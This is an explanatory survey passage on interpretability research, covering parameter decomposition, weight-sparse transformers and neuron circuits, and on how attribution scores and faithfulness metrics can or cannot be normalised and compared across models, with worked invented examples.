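Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into components, which is closer to Lipton's requirement that each parameter have an explanation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this approach and required the components to add up to the network's original parameters.

The 2025 version by Bushnaq and colleagues writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices. Each one reads a single pattern from its input and writes a single pattern to its output. A small additional network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each component $c$ for each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies every component by a random number $m_c$ between its importance and 1:

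$$W' = \sum_c m_c \, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

Here $V_c$ is the pattern that the component reads and $U_c$ is the pattern it writes. A component with importance 1 is left unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be anywhere from absent to fully present. Training rewards components for which the output stays the same whatever the random numbers are, and penalises high importance values.

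The random numbers rule out lookup tables, in which every training example has its own component, because the components for other examples would often be partly switched on and spoil the output.

The method split the first weight matrix of the 50-neuron network into 100 components, one for each input. In several other toy networks, the components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the true ones (a cosine similarity of 1.000, where 1 is perfect alignment). The earlier method had divided the 50-neuron network's second matrix into about 100 components, whereas the new one found 50 pieces that always act together as one. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result came from a badly chosen setting. Even so, two methods with the same aims divided a tiny network differently, much as an additive model can be divided in several ways.

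In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a successor method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The main change is that an optimiser also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage. The method found about 10,000 components in use, with an average of 205 needed for each word. The number in use hardly changed when they allowed between half and four times as many components, unlike with transcoders.

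The components did well on the description test. Many have recognisable roles, such as responding to words like "and", "or" and "but". After very weak activations were removed, the components' intruder-detection scores were similar to those of transcoders.

Reconstruction was less good. The original model's average prediction error was 2.71. The error was 2.72 with all the components present, but between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important ones, about what the original model had achieved after 8% to 12% of its training. The optimiser could still break the model by removing only "unimportant" components. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions (0 means identical) was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320.

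For the editing test, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for components that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed the output of one of these components so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit raised the probability of the letter "o" in the right places but had side effects elsewhere. A standard retraining method, given 947 examples, did better with fewer side effects. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had a few components devoted to emoticons, so the test shows that such edits are possible, not that they usually work.

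### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can train a network to be easier to decompose, instead of trying to decompose one that is already trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

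For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of connected parts that can do the task while every other part is fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons or similar units) and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

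Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict mistakes that nobody had seen yet, which is a demanding form of the editing test. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

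However, they chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because these seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found that the search for small circuits can produce readable ones that misrepresent the model. Drori tested the search on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Because the search has so many nodes available to delete, it can apparently produce a circuit that behaves in ways the full model doesn't.

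In another of Drori's tasks, the model completes sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this, and they were nearly always wrong when both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on those sentences, so it can't have been using that rule. Drori deleted nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which Drori thinks may give more faithful but larger circuits. Drori stresses that the fault lies in the search and may not be evidence against sparse training itself.

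Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the search by testing individual weights on ordinary text. The table gives the share of non-zero weights whose programs passed on the text used to write them, on new text, and reliably across ten more samples:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
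| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first column shows how misleading it can be to write and score a description on the same text. The last column supports the claim that sparse training helps, but 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still fail. Some of them may have meanings that these simple programs can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of a sparse model's parameters have explanations, because the zero weights are trivially interpretable. That is true, but counting the zero weights would make almost any sparse model look decomposable.

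Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They are still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Ordinary neurons may be better parts than most of this work assumes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed roughly as many parts.

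Earlier comparisons used the output of each layer, after a weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method for choosing the neurons closed the remaining gap.

The researchers also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer, even though its neurons' descriptions suggested a role in producing it.

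These results don't show that each neuron has a single meaning. The neurons in a small circuit for one task can do other things in other tasks, and the "Dallas" group includes a neuron described as responding mainly to Houston. The researchers also chose 23 of the 257 neurons based on their descriptions and did not establish what the other 234 contribute. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

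### Do readable parts make an understandable whole?

Even if every component had a clear description, the number of components would be a problem. The 67-million-parameter model uses 205 for an average word, about as many as the 200 curves in the additive model that was too large to simulate. A person following this model would also have to work out how the components affect one another, whereas the curves only had to be added up.

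Short explanations can leave out most of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues examined how their model closes an angle bracket in a mathematical expression. A circuit of 14 components gave the right answer when everything else was switched off, but it failed when an optimiser chose which of the other components to leave on. A circuit for closing the same bracket one variable earlier did pass this test, but it had 162 components. Their diagrams also show only how strongly each component influences the others, so nobody could use one to compute the model's output without running the model.

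Researchers might be able to explain whole behaviours by combining explanations of single predictions. If one set of components explains a model's output for one input and a second set explains it for another, then a model that keeps both sets should still give the right output for both inputs. This works only if components that are unimportant for an input don't interfere with its output, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether their components are robust enough. Gao and colleagues raise a more basic worry, that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

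People don't always need to understand the whole model. Someone who knows only the bracket-counting circuit can predict that the model will fail on long lists. But to find a problem nobody was looking for, like the asthma effect in the pneumonia model, people need parts they can browse without choosing a task first. Gao and colleagues chose a task first, and they think the bracket-counting circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of that task.

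## Can attribution scores be normalised so that models can be compared?

Researchers can normalise attribution scores to compare how different models divide their outputs among the features. But normalising removes information about how far the features moved each output, so a model that barely uses its input can look identical to one that depends on it completely. Raw scores keep that information, and they are comparable across models if the outputs have the same units and the scores use the same baseline input.

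### Why raw scores differ in size

Attribution scores have the same units as the output they explain. *SMACE* (Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company with one model that predicts the probability that a customer will leave and another that predicts the customer's lifetime value in euros. A feature might score 0.1 in the first model and 1,000 in the second, but that doesn't mean it matters 10,000 times as much in the second.

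Two classifiers with the same task can also have scores of different sizes because one set explains the logit and the other explains the probability. Multiplying by a fixed number can't convert one set into the other, because how much a one-point increase in the logit changes the probability depends on the starting point.

The size of attribution scores also depends on the model's confidence. Multiplying every weight and the intercept of a linear classifier by ten leaves its yes-or-no decisions unchanged, but makes its logits and their attribution scores ten times as large.

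The choice of baseline input changes the proportions between scores as well as their size, and normalising can't remove the change in proportions. For the loan applicant in the first section, late payments, debt ratio and account age make up 34%, 41% and 24% of the total absolute score when the baseline is all zeros, and 45%, 27% and 27% when it is a typical applicant. The feature with the largest share changes from debt ratio to late payments, although the model and the applicant are the same.

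### Three models with the same shares

Consider three invented models whose outputs are logits:

$$A = 2x_1 + x_2 \qquad B = 20x_1 + 10x_2 \qquad C = 5 + 0.02x_1 + 0.01x_2$$

Suppose both features lie between 0 and 1. The table shows the attribution scores for each model's output at $x = (1, 1)$, relative to a baseline of zero.

| Model | Scores | Total | Shares | Probability at the baseline | Probability at (1, 1) |
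|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 50% | 95% |
| B | 20 and 10 | 30 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 50% | almost 100% |
| C | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.03 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 99.33% | 99.35% |

B's logit is always ten times A's, so the two models make the same yes-or-no decision for every input. Someone who only cares about decisions can therefore normalise the scores and treat the models as equal.

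C's answer is yes for everyone because of the constant 5, but the constant gets no score, since it is also in the baseline output. C's shares correctly divide a change of 0.03 but don't show how small that change is. Whether it is negligible depends on how the output is used. If another rule acted only on outputs above 5.02, C's features would determine whether that rule applied.

Normalising gives A and B the same shares only if the scores explain logits. If Shapley values, the averages that SHAP estimates, explain the probability instead, A's features score about 0.30 and 0.15, so their shares are still close to two-thirds and one-third. In B, either feature alone raises the probability from 50% to almost 100%, so each scores 0.25 and has a share of one-half. The shares now differ even though the two models make identical decisions.

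### What each formula discards

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. The table shows four ways of normalising model A's scores and a pair of scores that nearly cancel.

| Divide by | Formula | Scores of 2 and 1 | Scores of 5 and −4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | $\phi_i / \sum_j \phi_j$ | 0.67 and 0.33 | 50 and −49 |
| Total absolute size | $\phi_i / \sum_j \lvert\phi_j\rvert$ | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.505 and −0.495 |
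| Maximum | $\phi_i / \max_j \lvert\phi_j\rvert$ | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and −0.98 |
| Range, after taking absolute values (min-max scaling) | $\dfrac{\lvert\phi_i\rvert - \min_j \lvert\phi_j\rvert}{\max_j \lvert\phi_j\rvert - \min_j \lvert\phi_j\rvert}$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

All four discard the overall size, so none of them can tell A from C.

When scores satisfy completeness, dividing each one by their signed sum gives that feature's fraction of the change in output. These fractions are easy to interpret when all the scores have the same sign. When positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the sum is close to zero and the fractions become very large. Dividing by the signed sum can also discard the direction of the effects. Scores of 5 and −4.9 become 50 and −49, and so do scores of −5 and 4.9, even though each feature has the opposite effect on the output.

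Dividing each score by the sum of the absolute scores avoids both problems and keeps every share between −1 and 1. But the shares depend on how many features the model has. The average absolute share is 25% in a model with four features and 0.25% in a model with 400, so a feature can have a smaller share in the larger model even if its effect is no smaller.

Dividing each score by the largest absolute score preserves signs and the ratios between scores. However, the strongest feature always gets 1 or −1, so the size of its score can't be used to compare two models. A feature's normalised score also doesn't reflect how much the other features contribute together. If the strongest feature has a score of 2, it becomes 1 whether the model has one other feature with a score of 1 or a hundred of them.

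Min-max scaling of absolute values discards the most information. It removes the signs, and it moves the zero point because the weakest feature always gets 0. Scores of 100, 99 and 98 become 1, 0.5 and 0, which makes the third feature look irrelevant.

### Dividing by the maximum adds noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object on statistical grounds to normalising by the maximum. They examined a test in which researchers replace some of a network's parameters with random values, then compare heatmaps from the original and randomised models to see whether they differ. The original version of the test divided each heatmap by a statistic based on its largest absolute score.

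The largest score depends on a single pixel, so it varies a lot from one heatmap to another. It also tends to grow with the number of pixels. If the scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest absolute score would average about 2.7 among 100 pixels and about 4.0 among 10,000. Dividing by the largest absolute score would make a typical pixel look about a third weaker in the larger heatmap, even though both heatmaps came from the same distribution.

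Binder and colleagues divide by the square root of the average squared score instead:

$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \phi_j^2}}$$

Every pixel contributes to this denominator. In the example with 10,000 pixels, it would typically vary by less than 1% between heatmaps, compared with roughly 7% for the maximum. They chose it over the standard deviation because it measures distance from zero rather than from the average score. For the methods they studied, a score of zero means that a pixel made no contribution, whereas the average has no particular meaning.

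They accept the maximum for displaying heatmaps, where colours need a bounded range, but say that display and comparison are different goals.

Their alternative measures how much two heatmaps differ, but not why. After this normalisation, the average squared difference between two heatmaps is 0 if they are identical and about 2 if they are unrelated and their scores average zero. Random noise would therefore score close to 2. In the experiments, some gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, came close to 2 when the researchers randomised the network. Binder and colleagues suspect that much of this difference is noise from the methods themselves rather than a strong response to the model.

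### Why researchers normalise anyway

Some tasks require putting scores from different models on a common scale. Lopardo and colleagues wanted to explain decisions that combine several models with fixed rules. Suppose a company offers a discount if a customer's risk of leaving is at least 50% and their lifetime value is at least €2,000. In this invented case, age and complaints score 0.05 and 0.15 in the risk model, while age and the monthly bill score €300 and €900 in the value model. Adding the raw scores would make complaints look irrelevant just because the value model's scores are in euros.

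SMACE takes these steps:

1. It divides each absolute score by the model's total absolute size. Age gets 25% in both models, complaints get 75% of the risk, and the monthly bill gets 75% of the value.
2. It gives each model a weight according to how close its prediction is to the rule's threshold, after rescaling predictions to run from 0 to 1. A prediction 0.1 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.9, and one 0.6 above it gets 0.4.
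3. It multiplies the shares by the weights and adds them up. If the risk has a weight of 0.9 and the value 0.4, complaints get 0.675, age gets 0.325 and the monthly bill gets 0.3.

If the rule also included age directly, age would get an additional contribution. The weights restore some information about which model matters, but they measure how close each prediction is to a threshold, not how far the features moved it. A model like C would still pass on its full weight to two features that it barely uses. Taking absolute values in the first step also removes information about whether complaints raised or lowered the predicted risk.

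Researchers also normalise to compare groups. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which a participant sees one player split 30 points with another, and can give up some of their own points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. They recruited 1,017 people and ran 1,017 simulated participants on each of four language models. For each of these five groups, they trained a classifier to predict when participants would punish, using the unfairness of the split, the cost of punishing, and the pleasantness and intensity of the participant's reported emotion.

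The classifiers predicted people's choices with 77% accuracy and the language models' choices with 88% to 99%. A more confident classifier tends to have larger SHAP scores, so the raw scores would partly reflect how predictable each group was. Liu and colleagues therefore divided each decision's SHAP scores by the sum of their absolute values.

For people, the average shares were 34% for unfairness, 31% for cost and 21% for the pleasantness of the emotion. For two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, pleasantness had the largest share, at 43% and 41%. Cost had a share of between 11% and 28% for the four language models.

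A factor with a smaller share can still have a larger effect. If the attribution scores totalled 2 for people and 3 for a language model, cost would score 0.61 for people (a 31% share) and 0.83 for the language model (a 28% share). The researchers based their conclusion that language models are less sensitive to cost on both the shares and a separate regression, in which punishment generally depended less on cost for language models than for people.

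The direction of an effect can also differ between groups. Liu and colleagues examined the signed scores and found that GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive, which a comparison of absolute shares would not show.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers with different architectures and roughly 9 to 88 million parameters. Some of the methods produce negative scores and others don't, and their scales differ greatly. The paper normalises the heatmaps by taking absolute values and applying min-max scaling, so that its measures reflect where the scores fall in the image rather than how large they are.

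This makes sense for a question about location, but taking absolute values can change the answer. One of their measures checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. If a pixel on the object scores 5 and one in the background scores −6, the highest-scoring pixel is on the object before taking absolute values and in the background afterwards.

Normalising also can't make an attribution method work equally well on every architecture. The researchers ranked the methods by this measure on each classifier, and the average correlation between two classifiers' rankings was only 0.35. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box for 98% of images on a standard convolutional network but for 55% on one of the newer transformers, below the roughly 61% expected from a random pixel. If two normalised heatmaps from different architectures differ, the models may use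 different parts of the image, or the attribution method may have failed on one of them.

Model size could also affect the score. Grad-CAM scored 70% on a smaller version of that transformer, but Nishankar and colleagues note that their design can't separate the effects of size and architecture.

### When raw scores can be compared

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, prove that raw Shapley values rank a feature correctly across two models under a certain condition. They use a version in which an absent feature takes its baseline value. Let $f$ and $g$ be two models with the same inputs, $\bar{x}_i$ the actual value of feature $i$, $x'_i$ its baseline value, and $z$ the values of all the other features. The condition is

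$$f(\bar{x}_i, z) - f(x'_i, z) \;\ge\; g(\bar{x}_i, z) - g(x'_i, z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

If changing feature $i$ from its baseline value to its actual value raises the output of $f$ at least as much as that of $g$, whatever values the other features take, then the score of feature $i$ is at least as high in $f$ as in $g$. This is because the score is a Shapley value, which is a weighted average of such changes, with the same weights in both models.

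In the three invented models, changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 always adds 2 to A, 20 to B and 0.02 to C. The theorem therefore guarantees that the raw score of $x_1$ is highest in B and lowest in C, while its share is the same in all three.

Chen and Guo also give an example from a language model that assigns companies to industries. They treat the probability of "technology" and the probability of "finance" as two models of the same sentence, which describes a company as "a leading AI lending marketplace". From the probabilities they report, we can check the condition for the word "AI":

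| Rest of the description | Effect of "AI" on technology | Effect of "AI" on finance |
|---|---|---|
| Without "lending" | +0.58 | −0.13 |
| With "lending" | +0.51 | −0.49 |
| Average (Shapley value) | about +0.55 | −0.31 |

The effect on technology is larger in both rows, so the condition holds and the scores have to be in the same order.

The theorem doesn't work in reverse. A higher score means a feature's average effect is larger, but its effect could still be smaller in some contexts. In another example, Chen and Guo apply FinBERT, a language model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1, to the same statement made once about Amazon and once about Coca-Cola. The word "earnings" scores 0.36 for Amazon and 0.61 for Coca-Cola. This shows the word raised the rating more on average for Coca-Cola, but not that it would do so in every version of the statement.

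Normalising can reverse a ranking, as it does for "stable", the other word scored. Its raw score is 0.38 for Amazon and 0.52 for Coca-Cola, but its share is 51% for Amazon and 46% for Coca-Cola, because the score for "earnings" rises even more from Amazon to Coca-Cola.

Shares can reverse a ranking even when the condition holds. In another model, $D = 3x_1 + 9x_2$, increasing $x_1$ by 1 always adds 3, compared with 2 in A, but the share of $x_1$ is 25% in D and 67% in A. The guarantee therefore applies to raw scores but not to normalised ones.

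Chen and Guo also asked whether people can compare *different* features in different models, such as gross margin for Amazon and earnings for Tesla. They found that this isn't possible in general, because the features may interact differently in each model. For example, take

$$f = 2x_1 - 2x_1x_2 \qquad g = x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

By itself, $x_1$ adds 2 to $f$, while $x_2$ adds 1 to $g$. But when the other feature is present, $x_1$ adds nothing to $f$ and $x_2$ adds 3 to $g$. The Shapley values average the two cases, so $x_1$ scores 1 in $f$ and $x_2$ scores 2 in $g$. The feature with the larger effect by itself therefore has the smaller score.

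Models without interactions, like A and D, don't have this problem, since each feature's effect is the same in every context. A stricter condition would also work in models with interactions. If the smallest effect of one feature in $f$ is larger than the largest effect of the other feature in $g$, their averages must be in the same order. But it is usually impossible to check every context in a large network.

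### Comparing how much accuracy depends on a feature

Another way to compare models is to measure how much worse their predictions become without the information in a feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici call this model reliance in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). They scramble a feature by giving each case the value from another case, which keeps the feature's overall distribution but removes its connection to the outcome. They then compare the model's loss, a measure of its average error, before and after scrambling.

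Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as the ratio of the two losses, but say that people could use the difference instead. The choice can decide which model appears to depend more on the feature, as these invented losses show:

| Model | Loss before | Loss after scrambling | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender's model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Second lender's model | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

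If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, scrambling the feature doubles the first lender's mistakes, adding 100 per 1,000 applicants, and raises the second lender's by half, adding 150. Someone who wants to know how many people would be harmed if the feature became unreliable needs the difference in loss. The ratio better measures how much of a model's present performance depends on the feature, but it can mislead when the original loss is close to zero. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 is a ratio of 11 but adds only 10 mistakes per 1,000.

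In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) likewise let the choice between the difference and the ratio depend on the application. They also show that, in linear models with squared-error loss, changing a feature's units does not affect the difference, but multiplying the outcome by $t$ multiplies the difference by $t^2$. Expressing house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars therefore makes every difference a million times as large. The ratio stays the same because both losses grow by the same factor.

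If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, model reliance gives sensible results for the three invented models. A and B always make the same decisions, so scrambling a feature affects them equally. C outputs yes for everyone, so scrambling changes nothing. Its model reliance is 0 as a difference and, provided it made some mistakes before scrambling, 1 as a ratio. Attribution shares couldn't distinguish C from the other two.

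Unlike attribution scores, however, model reliance describes accuracy over a whole dataset, so it can't explain one person's decision. It can also miss a feature that a model uses badly. If a feature changes many decisions but corrects as many mistakes as it causes, scrambling it may leave the loss unchanged.

Comparing two models can be misleading if many others would have been just as accurate. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a chosen type whose loss is within a set margin of a reference model's. If even the lowest value is large, every accurate model of that type relies heavily on the feature. If the range is wide, a difference between two lenders' models may only reflect which of several equally good models each lender trained.

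### Testing scores on models built to differ

Researchers rarely know which of two real networks depends more on a feature, so they can't check whether attribution scores rank the networks correctly. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained networks where they knew the answer. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photos of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

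The objects should matter much more to the object network than to the scene network, and Yang and Kim confirmed this by removing them. The object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly from 94% to 95.5%.

Their model contrast score is the average attribution to the object's pixels in the object network minus the average in the scene network:

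$$\text{contrast} = G_{\text{object}}(f_1) - G_{\text{object}}(f_2)$$

Here $f_1$ is the object network, $f_2$ is the scene network, and $G_{\text{object}}$ is the average over images that the network classified correctly. A good attribution method should give a large positive contrast. Grad-CAM did best among the methods that score pixels. Only TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept such as "dog", did better.

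In a finer test, Yang and Kim trained ten networks to classify scenes in photos with dogs pasted into them. The first network's training photos had dogs only in bamboo forests, and each later network's had them in one more type of scene, up to all ten. The more types of scene contained dogs, the less useful a dog was as a clue. Removing the dogs from the bamboo forests reduced accuracy on those photos from 97% to 78% for the first network but only from 95% to 93% for the last. The contrasts from TCAV and Grad-CAM followed this pattern closely. Those from the other methods changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges in every network.

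The researchers normalised each heatmap before averaging by keeping only positive scores, capping the top 1% and rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 1. The cap reduces the influence of any single extreme pixel, which partly answers the objection that Binder and colleagues later raised. But after rescaling, the contrast measures how bright the object is compared with the rest of the image. Two networks with the same pattern of scores would have a contrast of zero even if one set of scores were 100 times as large, as with A and C.

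The test is therefore evidence that some normalised heatmaps can detect a shift in what a network relies on, at least when the shift is as large as that between objects and scenes. It doesn't show that they can detect a difference in how much a network relies on its input overall.

### The same problem with logistic regression coefficients

In 2010, the sociologist Carina Mood gave a similar warning about logistic regression. A feature's coefficient depends partly on how much of the outcome the model leaves unexplained, even if the missing features are unrelated to the ones in the model. A larger coefficient in one group, or in a model with different features, therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger effect, though researchers often interpret it that way.

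Suppose that half of a lender's applicants have an unstable job, and that this is equally common among people with and without a late payment. In these invented figures, the default rates are:

| Applicants | No late payment | Late payment | Logit coefficient of a late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 10% | 50% | 2.20 |
| Unstable job | 50% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Everyone | 30% | 70% | 1.69 |

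The coefficient on late payments is 2.20 in a model that includes job stability and 1.69 in a model that omits it. The coefficient changes even though job stability and late payments are unrelated, whereas in the earlier flu example the weight on vaccination changed because age and vaccination were related. A late payment adds 40 percentage points to the probability of default in every row, which illustrates why Mood suggested comparing average effects on the probability.

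Attribution scores for logits have the same problem. When an applicant with a late payment and an unstable job is compared with one who has neither, the late payment scores 2.20 in the larger model and 1.69 in the smaller one. Normalising the scores makes the comparison worse. Job stability also scores 2.20 in the larger model, so the late payment's share is 50% in that model and 100% in the smaller one, where it is the only feature.

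Normalising can help when both models have the same features. If unexplained variation shrinks all the coefficients of one model by about the same factor, dividing by the total removes that factor. This supports the approach of Liu and colleagues, who used the same four features for every group and whose classifiers predicted people less accurately than they predicted language models. But it requires similar shrinkage for every feature, an assumption that is harder to justify for classifiers with complex interactions than for a simple logistic regression.

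### Which comparison each scale permits

The right scale depends on what someone wants to compare:

| Question about two models | Scale to use | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Which model's output does this feature change more? | Raw scores | Output units, baseline input and the input explained |
| In which model does this feature have a larger part of the total? | Signed scores divided by total absolute size | Feature list, baseline input and type of output (logit or probability) |
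| How similar are the patterns of two heatmaps? | Scores divided by the square root of their average square | Image, attribution method and baseline input |
| Which areas stand out within each heatmap? | Maximum or min-max scaling, for display | Nothing, if nobody compares the values across heatmaps |
| Which model would make more additional errors without this feature? | Difference in loss | Data and loss, including the units of the outcome |
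| Which model's error would grow by a larger factor? | Ratio of losses | Data and loss, with neither original loss close to zero |

Researchers who publish shares can preserve the overall size by also publishing the total. With shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and totals of 3, 30 and 0.03 for A, B and C, a reader can recover every raw score. The reader also needs the baseline output, which is 5 for C, to see that C's output is already yes before either feature contributes.

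## Can the faithfulness of attributions be compared between models?

The faithfulness of attributions can be compared between models only in a limited sense, and not with the faithfulness scores researchers usually report. Those scores depend on how many features a model relies on and how the features interact, so a perfect explanation of one model can score worse than a flawed explanation of another. Researchers can leave the attributions unchanged and rescale each faithfulness score relative to the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input. This fixes the simplest cases but doesn't fully work when features interact.

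### Removing features in ranked order

Suppose a classifier gives a movie review a 90% probability of being positive, and an attribution method ranks the review's words by their contribution. One way to check the ranking is to delete the top few words and see how far the probability falls. This fall is called comprehensiveness, and a large one suggests that the words mattered. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top words are kept, and it should be small if the ranking is right. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020 for rationales, which are sets of words that an explanation picks out without scoring them.

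Both results depend on how many words someone deletes. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids the choice by averaging over every number of deletions:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1..i})\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of features, and $x_{\setminus 1..i}$ is the input without the first $i$ features in the ranking. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines comprehensiveness as the AOPC when features are removed from highest-scoring to lowest, and sufficiency as the AOPC when they are removed in the reverse order. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good.

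Both measures use only the order of the scores. Scores of 10, 2 and 1 get the same grade as scores of 3, 2 and 1, so neither measure can detect attributions that rank the features correctly but exaggerate the strongest one.

### Perfect attributions with unequal grades

Edin and colleagues show the problem with two linear models of four yes-or-no features:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4 \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

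When all four features are 1, both models output 1, and the correct attribution scores are the weights. The table shows the total drop in each model's output as features are removed in the correct order.

| Features removed | Fall in $f_1$ | Fall in $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The attributions are exactly right for both models. $f_2$ scores higher only because one feature accounts for 70% of its output, so most of the drop comes at the first step. $f_2$ also does better on sufficiency, with 0.35 against 0.50.

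A worse explanation can even get a higher raw grade. Suppose an attribution method swaps the top two features of $f_2$, putting the weight of 0.2 ahead of the weight of 0.7. The falls are then 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Their average is 0.775, which is still higher than the 0.75 that $f_1$ gets for a perfect ranking.

### Dividing by the null difference

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) made an earlier proposal for normalising in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They measured how well words that people had highlighted as reasons for a label explained the predictions of different models. On five of six datasets, the highlighted words were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or a random forest. The rationales were the same for every model, so the difference came from the models.

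One cause is a model's default answer. A classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" even when its input was empty. People had highlighted nothing in one comment because it contained no attack. This empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0 on the scale that Carton and colleagues use, where 1 is best for both measures.

They correct for this with the null difference, which is the probability of the predicted class given the full input minus its probability given an empty input. Let $p(x)$ be the probability for the full input, $p(R)$ for the rationale alone, $p(x_{\setminus R})$ for everything except the rationale, and $p(\varnothing)$ for the empty input. Then

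$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R})}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{p(R) - p(\varnothing)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}$$

with both results limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gives 95% for the full input, 90% for the empty one and 91% for the rationale. The unnormalised sufficiency is 0.96, because the rationale loses only 4 points. The normalised value is 0.2, because the rationale recovers only 1 of the 5 points that the input contributes.

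After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than empty ones. On a fact-checking dataset, rationales had seemed more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones, but the correction removed most of that difference. A similar gap between negative and positive movie reviews remained, so the default answer can't have caused it.

Carton and colleagues score single rationales, but an AOPC can be divided by the null difference in the same way. Doing so does not change the scores of the two linear models, 0.75 and 0.90, because both models output 1 for the full input and 0 for the empty one, which makes the null difference 1. The division corrects for how much a model's output can change, but not for how many features contribute to that change.

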